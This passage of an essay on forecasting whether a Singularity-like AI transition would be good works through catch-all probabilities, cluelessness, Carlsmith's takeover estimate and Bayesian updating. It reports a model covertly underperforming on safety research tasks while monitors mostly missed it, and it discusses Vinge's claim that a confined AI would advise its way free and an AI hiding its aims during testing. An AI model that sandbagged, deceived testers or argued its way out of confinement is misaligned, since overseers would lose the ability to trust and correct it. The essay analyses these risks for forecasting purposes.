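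Bostrom's controversial response to the urn is to argue for stronger states, including global surveillance able to stop someone from using a black ball. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that his hypothesis throws a "wet blanket" over political liberty and technological progress. Surveillance on that scale might also create a new danger, because a government that could watch everyone might become impossible to remove.

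Changing the order is less drastic, and it gives people who fear stagnation and people who fear black balls some common ground. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to superintelligence. The best reason it gives for hurrying is that a superintelligence with the right aims could help humanity survive other risky inventions. But hurrying would leave less time to make sure it has those aims, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk. Slowing the other dangerous inventions instead would let superintelligence come first without losing that time. It would also make delaying superintelligence less risky, because fewer other dangers would arrive in the meantime.

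## Listing the endpoints, including those nobody has thought of

The rocket model doesn't cover how good life would be after an escape. To judge that, a forecaster has to list the lasting conditions that the transition could produce and decide which would be better than the baseline. This is possible despite Vinge's limit on prediction, because forecasters can foresee some things even about minds cleverer than their own, and they can reserve some probability for conditions they can't foresee.

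### Unknown details and unknown direction

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but they came to see that their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not imagine.

We may be able to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad even if we can't predict the details. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves, but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. If the grandmaster might be trying to lose, the beginner would have no idea how the game would end. Superior intelligence can make the result easier to predict when we know the aim, even though it makes the means harder to predict.

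Vinge made a prediction of this kind about confining an AI. If the AI thought like a person but a million times faster, each minute its keepers took to answer a question would give it nearly two years to think. Vinge could not say what advice it would offer them, but had little doubt that the advice would eventually set it free. He called this faster but humanlike thinking "weak superhumanity". A dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching one human insight, and Vinge expected a mind of a different kind from ours to be much harder to imagine than a fast one.

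Vinge described several possible endpoints, including extinction and a world in which humanlike minds serve as components of larger ones. He also held that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which ones to choose. That freedom would be useless if nobody could predict anything about where those conditions would lead.

The limit may also move as people approach it. *The event horizon is near*, a very short note, compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a surface beyond which an outside observer can never know anything. To someone falling in, the horizon always appears further down. If the comparison is right, forecasters will see more endpoints as the transition proceeds and will need to add them to any list written in 2026.

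### What physics, power and permanence tell us

Physical limits apply to every civilisation, however intelligent, so we can use them to predict some outcomes without knowing how the machines would work. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 170,000 trillion watts, so energy use can double only about 13 times before it matches the incoming sunlight. Heat would cause trouble much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A civilisation that released a hundred times as much heat as today, from nuclear fusion for example, would warm Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Unlimited industrial growth on Earth would therefore harm the people living there, whatever the machines were making, unless somebody limited the industry or moved it into space.

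The aims of whoever holds power matter even more. Vinge repeats a remark by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that governments with that technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Rulers today need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so even selfish rulers have a reason to keep them healthy. If machines did all the work and fighting, people would have to rely on the rulers' goodwill or on laws the rulers could not break.

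Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" for this situation, which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge calls the idea wonderful but says most of his friends don't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains.

A forecaster can also ask which outcomes are irreversible. Mass unemployment might be miserable for a generation, but people could still end it, so it is a stage on the way to an endpoint. Extinction is permanent, and a tyranny policed by machines might be nearly so. Good conditions are often easier to lose. A free world with a constant risk of falling into permanent tyranny would eventually fall, so a good society counts as an endpoint only if something protects it from such a fall.

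### Dividing the outcomes

A forecaster might start with a list such as extinction, AI takeover, dictatorship and utopia. These overlap. An AI that took over might kill everyone or rule as a dictator, so the forecaster could count the same disaster twice. The list also leaves out some outcomes, such as an ordinary democracy that is somewhat richer than today's.

Asking questions in a fixed order avoids both faults, because each question divides only what the previous one left over. The first might be whether any people are left a thousand years after the transition begins. If there are, the next is who can change the most basic laws. The last is whether the transition made life better than the baseline for the people the forecaster has decided to count. One forecaster's answers might look like this:

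| Endpoint | Better than the baseline | Worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No people are left | 1% | 10% |
| AI systems that people cannot overrule hold power | 9% | 7% |
| A small group of people holds power | 5% | 6% |
| The public holds power | 30% | 2% |
| **Total for the known endpoints** | **45%** | **25%** |

The 1% in the first row is for a world in which people lived long, happy lives and chose to have no children. The remaining 30% is the catch-all for outcomes that nobody has thought of and for worlds in which the questions no longer apply. If minds had copied and merged as Vinge imagined, it might make no sense to ask how many people were left or which of them held power.

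Much is unknown even within the known endpoints. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, divides the future into control by "rogue" AI, control by relatively benevolent people, control by relatively malevolent people, and everything else. A rogue AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might take over and leave humanity 1% of the reachable universe. By Forethought's count of 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, that 1% would be more than ten billion for each person now alive.

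Suppose a forecaster scores the paperclip world at −100 and the world with the 1% share at +50. If a takeover has an 80% chance of leading to the paperclip world, the average score given a takeover is −70. If the chance is 20%, the average is +20. DiGiovanni uses the same two sets of weights to show that the evidence may not favour either. More questions would help, but each one multiplies the number of categories, and people can think carefully about only a few.

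### How much the catch-all matters

The forecaster in the table can be sure of a 45% chance of a good outcome. If *g* is the share of the catch-all that would turn out to be good, the full chance is

45% + 30% × *g*.

This lies between 45% and 75%. It falls below 50% only if *g* is under one sixth, because the unknown outcomes then contribute less than 5 of their 30 percentage points. A forecaster who thinks *g* is above one sixth can therefore conclude that a good outcome is more likely than not, without knowing *g* exactly.

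A range like this is an imprecise probability, which people use when the evidence does not support a single number. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball is exactly one third, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds.

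The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the catch-all. The next table keeps the ratio of known good to known bad at 45 to 25 and changes only how much the forecaster reserves:

| Catch-all | Known good | Known bad | Chance of a good outcome | Share of the catch-all that must be good to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 32% | 58% to 68% | None |
| 30% | 45% | 25% | 45% to 75% | 17% |
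| 60% | 26% | 14% | 26% to 86% | 40% |

Old forecasts offer some guidance on how much probability to give outcomes missing from the list. A forecaster could collect lists of possible outcomes that people made before earlier technological changes and count how often the real outcome was missing. If three lists in ten missed it, 30% would be a sensible starting estimate. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests a related test, which is to compare forecasting methods across fields where people have discovered overlooked considerations at different rates, and see which methods still perform well when such discoveries are frequent.

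History gives less evidence about how much of the catch-all would be good. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policy-maker might expect the worst because the surprises from past technologies damaged nature and society. Early industrialists, for example, did not know that their factories would change the climate. But the book also describes the scientists who, in the late 1960s, first sent information between computers the size of small houses. Few people then foresaw that this would lead to pocket-sized computers with access to nearly all human knowledge.

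The historical record is also biased towards optimism, because nobody would be left to record a surprise that killed everyone. And past surprises happened while people still ran the world. They make it hard to believe that five in six unknown outcomes would be bad, but they cannot rule it out.

The average value of the transition is more sensitive to the catch-all, because the catch-all may contain outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose each known good endpoint scores +10 and each known bad one −10, so that together they contribute 4.5 − 2.5 = +2. If a tenth of the catch-all scores −100 and the rest scores zero, the total falls to −1. The baseline needs its own catch-all, since a world without the transition would also have surprises.

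### Why equal odds cannot fill the gap

One could treat half the catch-all as good, which would make the forecast 60%. This relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle works well for dice because the faces are alike in every way that affects the roll, so there is one natural way to count the possibilities.

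Forecasters who don't know which futures are more likely might give each one an equal chance, but the result depends on how they divide up the futures, and there is no natural way to do that. Someone who divides them into good and bad gets a one-half chance of a good one. Someone who divides them into extinction, tyranny, stagnation and prosperity gets one quarter. If every number of survivors from zero to ten billion is equally likely, extinction has a chance of about one in ten billion. If each person separately has an even chance of surviving, extinction is less likely still, and about half of humanity will almost certainly live.

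The problem remains even if everyone agrees on what to measure. Suppose all we know about the transition is that it will take between 1 and 100 years. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than ten years is 9%. But we could describe the same range as a speed, between 1% and 100% of the transition per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than ten years is 91%.

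If the odds of survival were fixed at 50%, it would also follow that neither safety research nor a deliberate attempt to build a murderous machine could change them. Nobody believes this, so people must have some evidence about the direction of the outcome.

For the same reason, forecasters can't assume that the unknown good and bad outcomes cancel out. DiGiovanni points out that each newly discovered possibility is evidence about those still undiscovered. A forecaster who finds three unexpected dangers in a row should become more pessimistic about the rest of the catch-all. It's hard to say how much more, since people may have found the dangers first only because they were looking for them.

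### Whether good futures are a small target

Pessimists often argue that good futures are rare among all possible ones. People need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures to stay alive, and they need freedom, company, variety and much else to live well. Suppose a good future has to meet ten conditions, and half of the possible futures meet each one, independently of the others. Then only one future in 1,024 meets all ten. A powerful machine with no interest in people would have no reason to choose a good one. A machine with almost the right aims could also fail badly. If its makers had left out variety, it might give everyone the same pleasant experience forever.

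The reply is that people don't pick futures at random. Very few of the possible arrangements of a pile of bricks are houses, but most bricks end up in buildings because builders put them there on purpose. Companies also have a reason to make what people want, since those that disappoint their customers tend to lose them to rivals. If people's efforts made each of the ten conditions 95% likely, the chance of meeting all ten would be about 60% if the conditions were independent. It could be higher, because they probably aren't independent. For example, a machine that cared enough about people to protect their freedom would probably also protect their air.

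But builders succeed because they can see a wall leaning and straighten it. Markets correct mistakes only when buyers notice the harm and can take their money elsewhere. Markets did little about the greenhouse effect, which mostly harmed people who weren't part of the sale. Markets also serve people in proportion to what those people can spend, and most people get their money by working. If machines took over the work, markets would serve whoever owned the machines.

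The small-target argument is therefore strong for futures that indifferent machines would choose and weak for futures that people choose and can correct. It is a reason to doubt the 9% in the table of endpoints for good outcomes under AI systems that people cannot overrule, but it gives little reason to doubt the 30% for good outcomes under public control. Most of the disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct mistakes.

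### A number, a range or no verdict

Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle the catch-all, and each would have a forecaster report something different.

Abner Shimony, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1970 that scientists should include a catch-all among their hypotheses without assigning it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, develop the idea with the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which is 3.2 million times as likely if the kitchen is careless. The inspector then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If the inspector had given that possibility a 1% chance at the start, and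 split the rest evenly between the careful and careless kitchens, its probability would now be 98%.

Following Shimony, our forecaster would leave the catch-all blank and report only the relative probabilities of the known endpoints. Good endpoints make up 45 of their 70 percentage points, so the forecaster would report a 64% chance of a good outcome if the true endpoint is on the list. This is honest, but most people want to know the chance of a good outcome whether or not it is on the list.

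Researchers still leave unknown possibilities out of their estimates. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that combines several theories of consciousness to estimate whether AI systems are conscious. The team considered reserving some probability for an unknown theory, but decided against it because they didn't know how much to reserve or what such a theory would predict. They warn that the results reflect only the current set of theories.

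Giving the catch-all a single number creates a different problem, which the philosopher John Earman described in 1992. Each new theory has to take its probability from the catch-all, so later theories tend to get less. If each newly discovered endpoint took half of what remained of our forecaster's 30%, the fifth would get less than 1%, even if it were the most plausible. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by representing the catch-all with a set of probabilities instead of one number. When a new hypothesis is added from the catch-all, their rule doesn't change the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities.

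Steele and Stefánsson deny that any such rule holds in general, because a new possibility may also be evidence about the old ones. Someone who first realises that an AI could hide its aims during testing has discovered a new danger, but also has a reason to think bad outcomes under AI control are more likely and good ones less likely, so the ratio of their probabilities should change.

Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless think people can put a number on what they may have missed. They doubt that anyone can make sense of "all other ways the world might be", so their catch-all covers only the possibilities a person suspects are missing. In one example, someone planning a trip to the beach gives sunshine 40%, cloud 40% and some forgotten kind of weather 20%. To choose such numbers, they propose that your probability now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have once you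 know what you had missed. If our forecaster expects to end up at 50% or 70%, with equal chances, they should report 60% today.

This allows for caution. A policy-maker might favour cooling the planet with reflective particles in every case anyone has described, and still decline because the unknown cases seem bad enough to outweigh the rest. A forecaster could reject a transition for the same reason. But the rule assumes that the person will only become aware of more possibilities and will otherwise reason as before. Steele and Stefánsson set aside experiences that transform how someone thinks, and a transition that altered human minds might well be one. The forecaster also needs evidence for the expected 50% and 70%, and without it would have to guess those figures instead.

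In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves separates simple from complex cases of ignorance about consequences. Mogensen retells a story about a boy who saved another from drowning in the Danube and later said the other boy was Adolf Hitler. Before any such rescue, a disastrous result is no more likely than a wonderful one, so the rescuer can ignore both. Greaves defends the principle of indifference in simple cases like this.

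In complex cases, people have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Giving out mosquito nets saves children, which may increase the population. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer, which may reduce it. People also disagree about whether a larger or smaller population would be better. The Singularity is a complex case, because there are strong reasons to expect both great benefits and great harms. A forecaster who follows Greaves could report a range such as 45% to 75%, but could not split the catch-all in half. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, indifference may be unsafe even for the drowning boy, and ignorance about distant consequences is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

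Mogensen draws a stronger conclusion. He represents a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities and considers the maximality rule, by which the person should prefer one option only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. He compares a charity that saves a child's life for about $4,500 by giving out mosquito nets with one that spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The distant effects of both, including those on the risk of extinction, are so uncertain that, under this rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good overall need not prefer the nets.

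If our forecaster scores good outcomes at +10 and bad ones at −10, the transition has an expected value of −1 at the bottom of the range and +5 at the top. Mogensen's rule then gives no preference for or against it, although most of the range is favourable. The rule can also let people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your probability that it will rain ranges from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both earns you $5 whether or not it rains, but the rule permits you to refuse each one. Mogensen acknowledges this problem, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, and replies that rival rules also have faults.

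A more serious difficulty for a forecaster is deciding how wide the range should be. Mogensen admits that his argument rests largely on an intuition that the range is wide enough to include both verdicts. Our own range depends on the exact figures of 45% and 25%, which are guesses.

DiGiovanni goes furthest, concluding that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, should suspend judgement about which actions would achieve it. His example is research on AI control, meaning safeguards that limit what an untrusted AI can do. He guesses that such work could change the chance of a permanent rogue takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, because it might prevent a takeover but might also make companies complacent. He says the numbers are made up, which is his point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The possibilities people think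 of are also a biased sample, shaped by their interests and by what their friends discuss.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that people also face unknown possibilities in ordinary decisions without being clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life people usually understand what causes what and have a record of success, whereas people who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly run into unexpected considerations that reverse the verdict. This is a good reply, but it makes cluelessness a matter of degree, and it is most convincing for questions that include distant galaxies and trillions of years. Whether the transition will be good for the people alive when it begins, over the next thousand years, is a much smaller question, and there is far more evidence about what those people need. For that question, our forecaster can reasonably report 45% to 75%,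 while warning that the verdict changes if fewer than one in six of the unknown outcomes would be good. If the question covers everyone who will ever live, the range should be much wider, and suspending judgement becomes a serious option.

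## Building an estimate and revising it

The forecaster's 45% for known good endpoints and 25% for known bad ones were guesses. A forecaster can improve on them by looking at similar past cases, breaking the path to a good outcome into steps, and revising the estimate as evidence arrives. Each method has typical errors, some large enough to make a likely outcome look unlikely.

### What earlier transitions did to people

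A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. If 70 of 100 similar bridges went over budget, 70% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will. The closest precedents for the Singularity are the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and for a long time it seems to have made most people's lives worse. Skeletons from many early farming villages are shorter than those of earlier foragers and show more tooth decay and disease. Farming fed more people on the same land, so populations grew, but the typical farmer worked hard and ate a poor diet. It is doubtful whether ordinary people lived better than foragers until the last two or three centuries.

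Industrialization brought gains much faster, though still too late for many who lived through it. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In the 1840s, life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30. The later gains were large, with average life expectancy worldwide rising from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70 today.

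Whether each transition looks beneficial therefore depends on when someone judges it. Farming would probably have looked like a mistake after 1,000 years, the period used in the sample question about the Singularity. Industrialisation would have looked doubtful after 50 years and excellent after 200. The judgment also depends on whose interests count. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them raised in crowded sheds, so anyone who counts animals' interests might conclude that industrialisation has done more harm than good.

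Even if everyone agreed on whether each past transition was good, two cases would support only a rough estimate of the odds. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible rate of success as equally likely, then after *s* good outcomes in *n* cases, the chance that the next is good is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If both transitions were good, the chance is 3/4, but the middle 90% of the forecaster's probability for the underlying rate runs from 37% to 98%. If only industry was good, the chance is 1/2 and the range is 14% to 86%. These ranges also rest on the principle of indifference, the starting assumption that all rates are equally likely, which is unreliable here.

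Other reference classes support different conclusions. In October 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued at a European Parliament workshop that human life has been getting better and that there is good reason to expect this to continue, according to the Parliament's scientific foresight body (STOA, 2018). In his introduction to the workshop's papers, published in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), Philip Boucher observed that people can argue rationally for optimism or pessimism, depending on whether they look, for example, at lifespans or at extinctions and carbon dioxide.

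A much gloomier reference class consists of species that came to share the world with a more intelligent one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers an argument based on this class in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The argument is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, apparently because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. People can also influence how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees couldn't influence how humans evolved.

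People ran the world throughout the farming and industrial transitions, so those cases are most informative about futures in which people stay in control, and much less informative about whether they will.

### The case for conditional optimism

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, considered futures in which people stay in control. His workshop paper, *Scaling Up Humanity*, argues for what he calls "conditional optimism". He assumed that people had overcome the main dangers of AI and asked how good life could then become, without trying to predict what would happen.

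His first condition is that people solve the control problem, so that AI systems pursue the goals people intend without causing harm while they learn, misunderstanding their instructions or resisting human control. His second, political condition is that societies keep a few people from gathering too much wealth and power, and that developers avoid races in which they neglect safety to get ahead.

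If both conditions hold, Brundage expects AI to speed up almost any task, because people can copy a capable program and run it as widely as their hardware allows. Some discoveries would come sooner, and others would become possible because human memory and reasoning would no longer limit them. Brundage sees no clear reason why ageing must always be part of human life.

AI could also help people cooperate. Two countries may both want to disarm but refuse because neither can check whether the other is doing so. AI systems could monitor a treaty on a scale that human inspectors cannot, and auditors could examine the code to confirm that no official sees private data. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would keep the data unreadable even to the AI.

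The last benefit is a society where nobody has to work to have a high standard of living. Brundage suggests that life in it could be at least as good as any human life so far, because no clear physical limit prevents people from providing such lives widely once machines can do all the work. Earlier leisured classes often depended on slaves. Relying on machines could avoid that injustice if the machines cannot suffer, or if people treat them well.

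This is a good argument that the benefits could be very large. For an estimate, it supports a high probability in one part of the following sum:

P(good) = P(conditions hold) × P(good, if they hold) + P(conditions fail) × P(good, if they fail).

Brundage does not estimate the probability that the conditions hold, though that probability may matter most. He says only that he knows of no reason the difficulties should be insurmountable. The benefits could also undermine the conditions, because a system that can monitor every treaty could help a dictator detect all opponents. Brundage warns that AI could support a stable worldwide tyranny.

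In the same collection, the computer scientist Peter Bentley dismisses the worry about control. He argues that intelligence grows only under pressure from difficult problems, so AI will become only as intelligent as people force it to be. But developers now apply that pressure deliberately, by training AI on ever harder problems. Bentley also expects people to shape AI to their needs, as they have shaped crops and pets. But breeders had many generations to correct their mistakes, and their animals could not take control of the breeding.

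### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can estimate the chance that several conditions hold by multiplying conditional probabilities. The physicist Michael Nielsen did this for the arrival of the Singularity in a blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011). Let *A* be the arrival of computers with human-level intelligence within 100 years, *B* their rapid and repeated improvement of their own intelligence, and *C* the resulting transformation of the world. Since *C* requires *B* and *B* requires *A*,

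P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *B*).

Nielsen looked for the range of views that a reasonable person could hold. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nielsen concluded that nobody should give *A* a probability of 1% or 99%, because either figure would require a deep understanding of thought that nobody had. He allowed 10% to 90% for each of the first two steps and 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 0.2% to 73%. Narrower ranges for people with moderate views give about 1% to 50%.

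Nielsen concluded that the Singularity deserved serious attention, since even a determined sceptic should give it a chance of about one in 500. The sceptic's figures now look too low. Someone who gives *A* at least 50% after the mathematical results of 2026, but keeps Nielsen's lowest figures for the other steps, gets a chance of at least 1%. These are estimates of whether the Singularity will happen, not of whether it would be good.

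Carlsmith used a longer chain to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It concerns systems that can outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
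| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the third figure below half partly because testing should reveal many faults before release, and because a system would need particular motives to pretend to be safe. The fifth is also below half because $1 trillion of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements.

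In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each step. In the original estimate, low figures for every step gave a total of about 1% and high ones about 40%, and he said his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The 5% needs two adjustments before it can be used to judge the Singularity. First, a forecast that assumes the transition will happen should leave out the first step, the probability that such systems arrive at all, which raises the figure to about 8%. Second, the remaining 92% includes many bad outcomes, because Carlsmith left out cases in which people use AI to oppress others.

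### How long chains mislead

Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this method the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, for a combined chance of 1/64. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

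A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the next stage should be higher. Forecasters who know this may still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. And because people tend to choose moderate probabilities, adding steps pushes the product towards zero. In Trump's case, the market's 74% implied chances of roughly 90% and 80% at the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident in advance.

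A commenter on Nielsen's post raised the same problem. They proposed adding a step, that the new intelligences would care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two cannot change the product, which is true if the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. But the commenter pointed out that if each new step gets Nielsen's usual range of 20% to 90%, their product runs from 4% to 81%. This lowers the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a Singularity from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new evidence about AI.

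Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for multiplying a long chain of probabilities about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman objected to the word "fallacy". He had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes to revival because he thought them unlikely. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, reported that its best forecasters used such chains all the time. Kaufman is right that the multiplication is sound, and one failed prediction about Trump proves little about the method. But estimates made this way do usually come out too low, as Yudkowsky argued, and the error grows with the length of the chain.

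A long chain of steps makes the outcome at its end look too unlikely, so the estimate is too optimistic if the chain leads to catastrophe and too pessimistic if it leads to a good outcome. Someone who lists seven things that must go right and gives each an 80% chance gets a 21% chance of success. Lists of separate dangers can also produce too much pessimism. Ten independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, so a forecaster who slightly overestimates each danger will greatly overestimate the total.

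Carlsmith tried to guard against these errors by restating his argument with three steps instead of six, and by listing ways for humanity to be safe instead of ways for it to lose control. He adjusted the figures to make the versions agree, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right. He also warned that an argument with fewer steps can hide conditions that a longer one would reveal.

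A safer method is to build one chain of steps to a good outcome and another to a bad one, without adjusting either to fit the other. If "good" means better than the baseline and "bad" means no better, the two totals should add up to 100%. If each chain has six steps at 70%, each comes to about 12%, and together they cover only 24% of the possibilities. Some of the step probabilities must be too low, or some routes must be missing.

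### A worked example

Suppose a good outcome requires that developers keep control of their AI systems, no small group uses AI to seize power, and most people share in the gains. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

They are probably not independent. Governments and companies that manage one of these tasks well are more likely to manage the others. Suppose half of the possible worlds are competent, with a 95% chance at each step, and the other half are not, with a 65% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all three succeed is

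0.5 × 0.95<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.65<sup>3</sup> = 0.43 + 0.14 = 57%.

The chance is higher because success at one step is evidence of a competent world. After one success, the probability that the world is competent rises from 50% to 59%, so the chance of success at the second step is 83%. After two successes, the probability of a competent world is 68%, and the chance of success at the third step is 85%. The difference grows with the number of steps. With six steps, the chance that all of them succeed is 26% if they are independent and 41% if they depend on which kind of world we are in.

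To see which input matters most, a forecaster can vary each one over a plausible range while keeping the others fixed:

| Input | Plausible range | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds that are competent | 20% to 80% | 39% to 74% |
| Chance per step in incompetent worlds | 50% to 80% | 49% to 68% |
| Chance per step in competent worlds | 90% to 98% | 50% to 61% |

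Adding one percentage point to the last row raises the result by about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.6 for each of the others. But the forecaster is much less certain about the share of competent worlds, so uncertainty about that input changes the result most. Research on whether governments and companies can handle AI would therefore improve this estimate more than a more precise figure for how well competent ones would do.

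The 57% is the chance that all three steps succeed, not the chance of a good outcome. Things could still go badly if all three succeed, or turn out well if one fails, for instance if a system that people no longer control happens to treat them kindly. If the chance of a good outcome is 95% when all three succeed and 15% when they don't, with both figures allowing for the catch-all, the earlier sum gives 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.15, or about 60%.

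### Revising the number

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move when new evidence arrives. Call a world good if the transition will turn out better than the baseline, and bad if it won't. The odds of a good world after an observation are

odds before × P(observation in a good world) / P(observation in a bad world).

A 60% chance of a good outcome means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the forecaster then sees something twice as likely in bad worlds as in good ones, the odds halve to 0.75, which is a 43% chance. The same calculation works with 100 imaginary worlds, 60 good and 40 bad. If the observation occurs in 30% of the good worlds and 60% of the bad ones, it occurs in 18 good worlds and 24 bad ones. Good worlds are therefore 18 of the 42 where it occurs, or 43%.

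An observation that is likely in a good world may still be weak evidence that we live in one. Suppose 60 of 100 possible worlds are good, and the observation occurs in 90% of the good worlds and 80% of the bad ones. It then occurs in 54 good worlds and 32 bad ones, so seeing it raises the chance of a good world only from 60% to 63%. People often ask whether they would expect the news they see if things were going well, but forget to ask whether they would also expect it if things were going badly.

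Looking for a sign and not finding it is also evidence. In the first example, if the forecaster looks for the bad sign and finds nothing, 42 good worlds and 16 bad ones remain, and the chance of a good world rises to 72%. Anyone who plans to become more pessimistic if an AI system deceives its testers should become more optimistic, perhaps only slightly, if competent testers look for deception and find none. Writing down both revisions in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome results.

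Pieces of evidence can overlap. Ten articles about one incident are hardly better evidence than one article, so multiplying by a separate likelihood ratio for each would count the incident ten times.

### What some findings of 2026 are worth

The gains in science and medicine are real. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on its model's designs showed evidence of binding to five chosen targets in laboratory tests. In September, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that it had begun a late-stage trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. These results support Brundage's claim that AI can speed up valuable work, and are a reason to expect larger benefits if the transition goes well. They have less effect on the chance of the transition going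 well, because AI that later escaped human control or helped a dictator would probably have been useful in medicine first. The revision to that chance should therefore be small, like the one from 60% to 63%.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. This is mildly good news if slower progress would give people more time to correct mistakes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) weakens that finding, because it reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

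Outsiders can't easily settle such questions, because companies control much of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

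OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is stronger evidence, and it favors a worse outcome. On matched coding tasks, the model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. Results like these are more likely if developers are losing control, and they are a particular problem for plans to have AI do the research that makes later AI safe.

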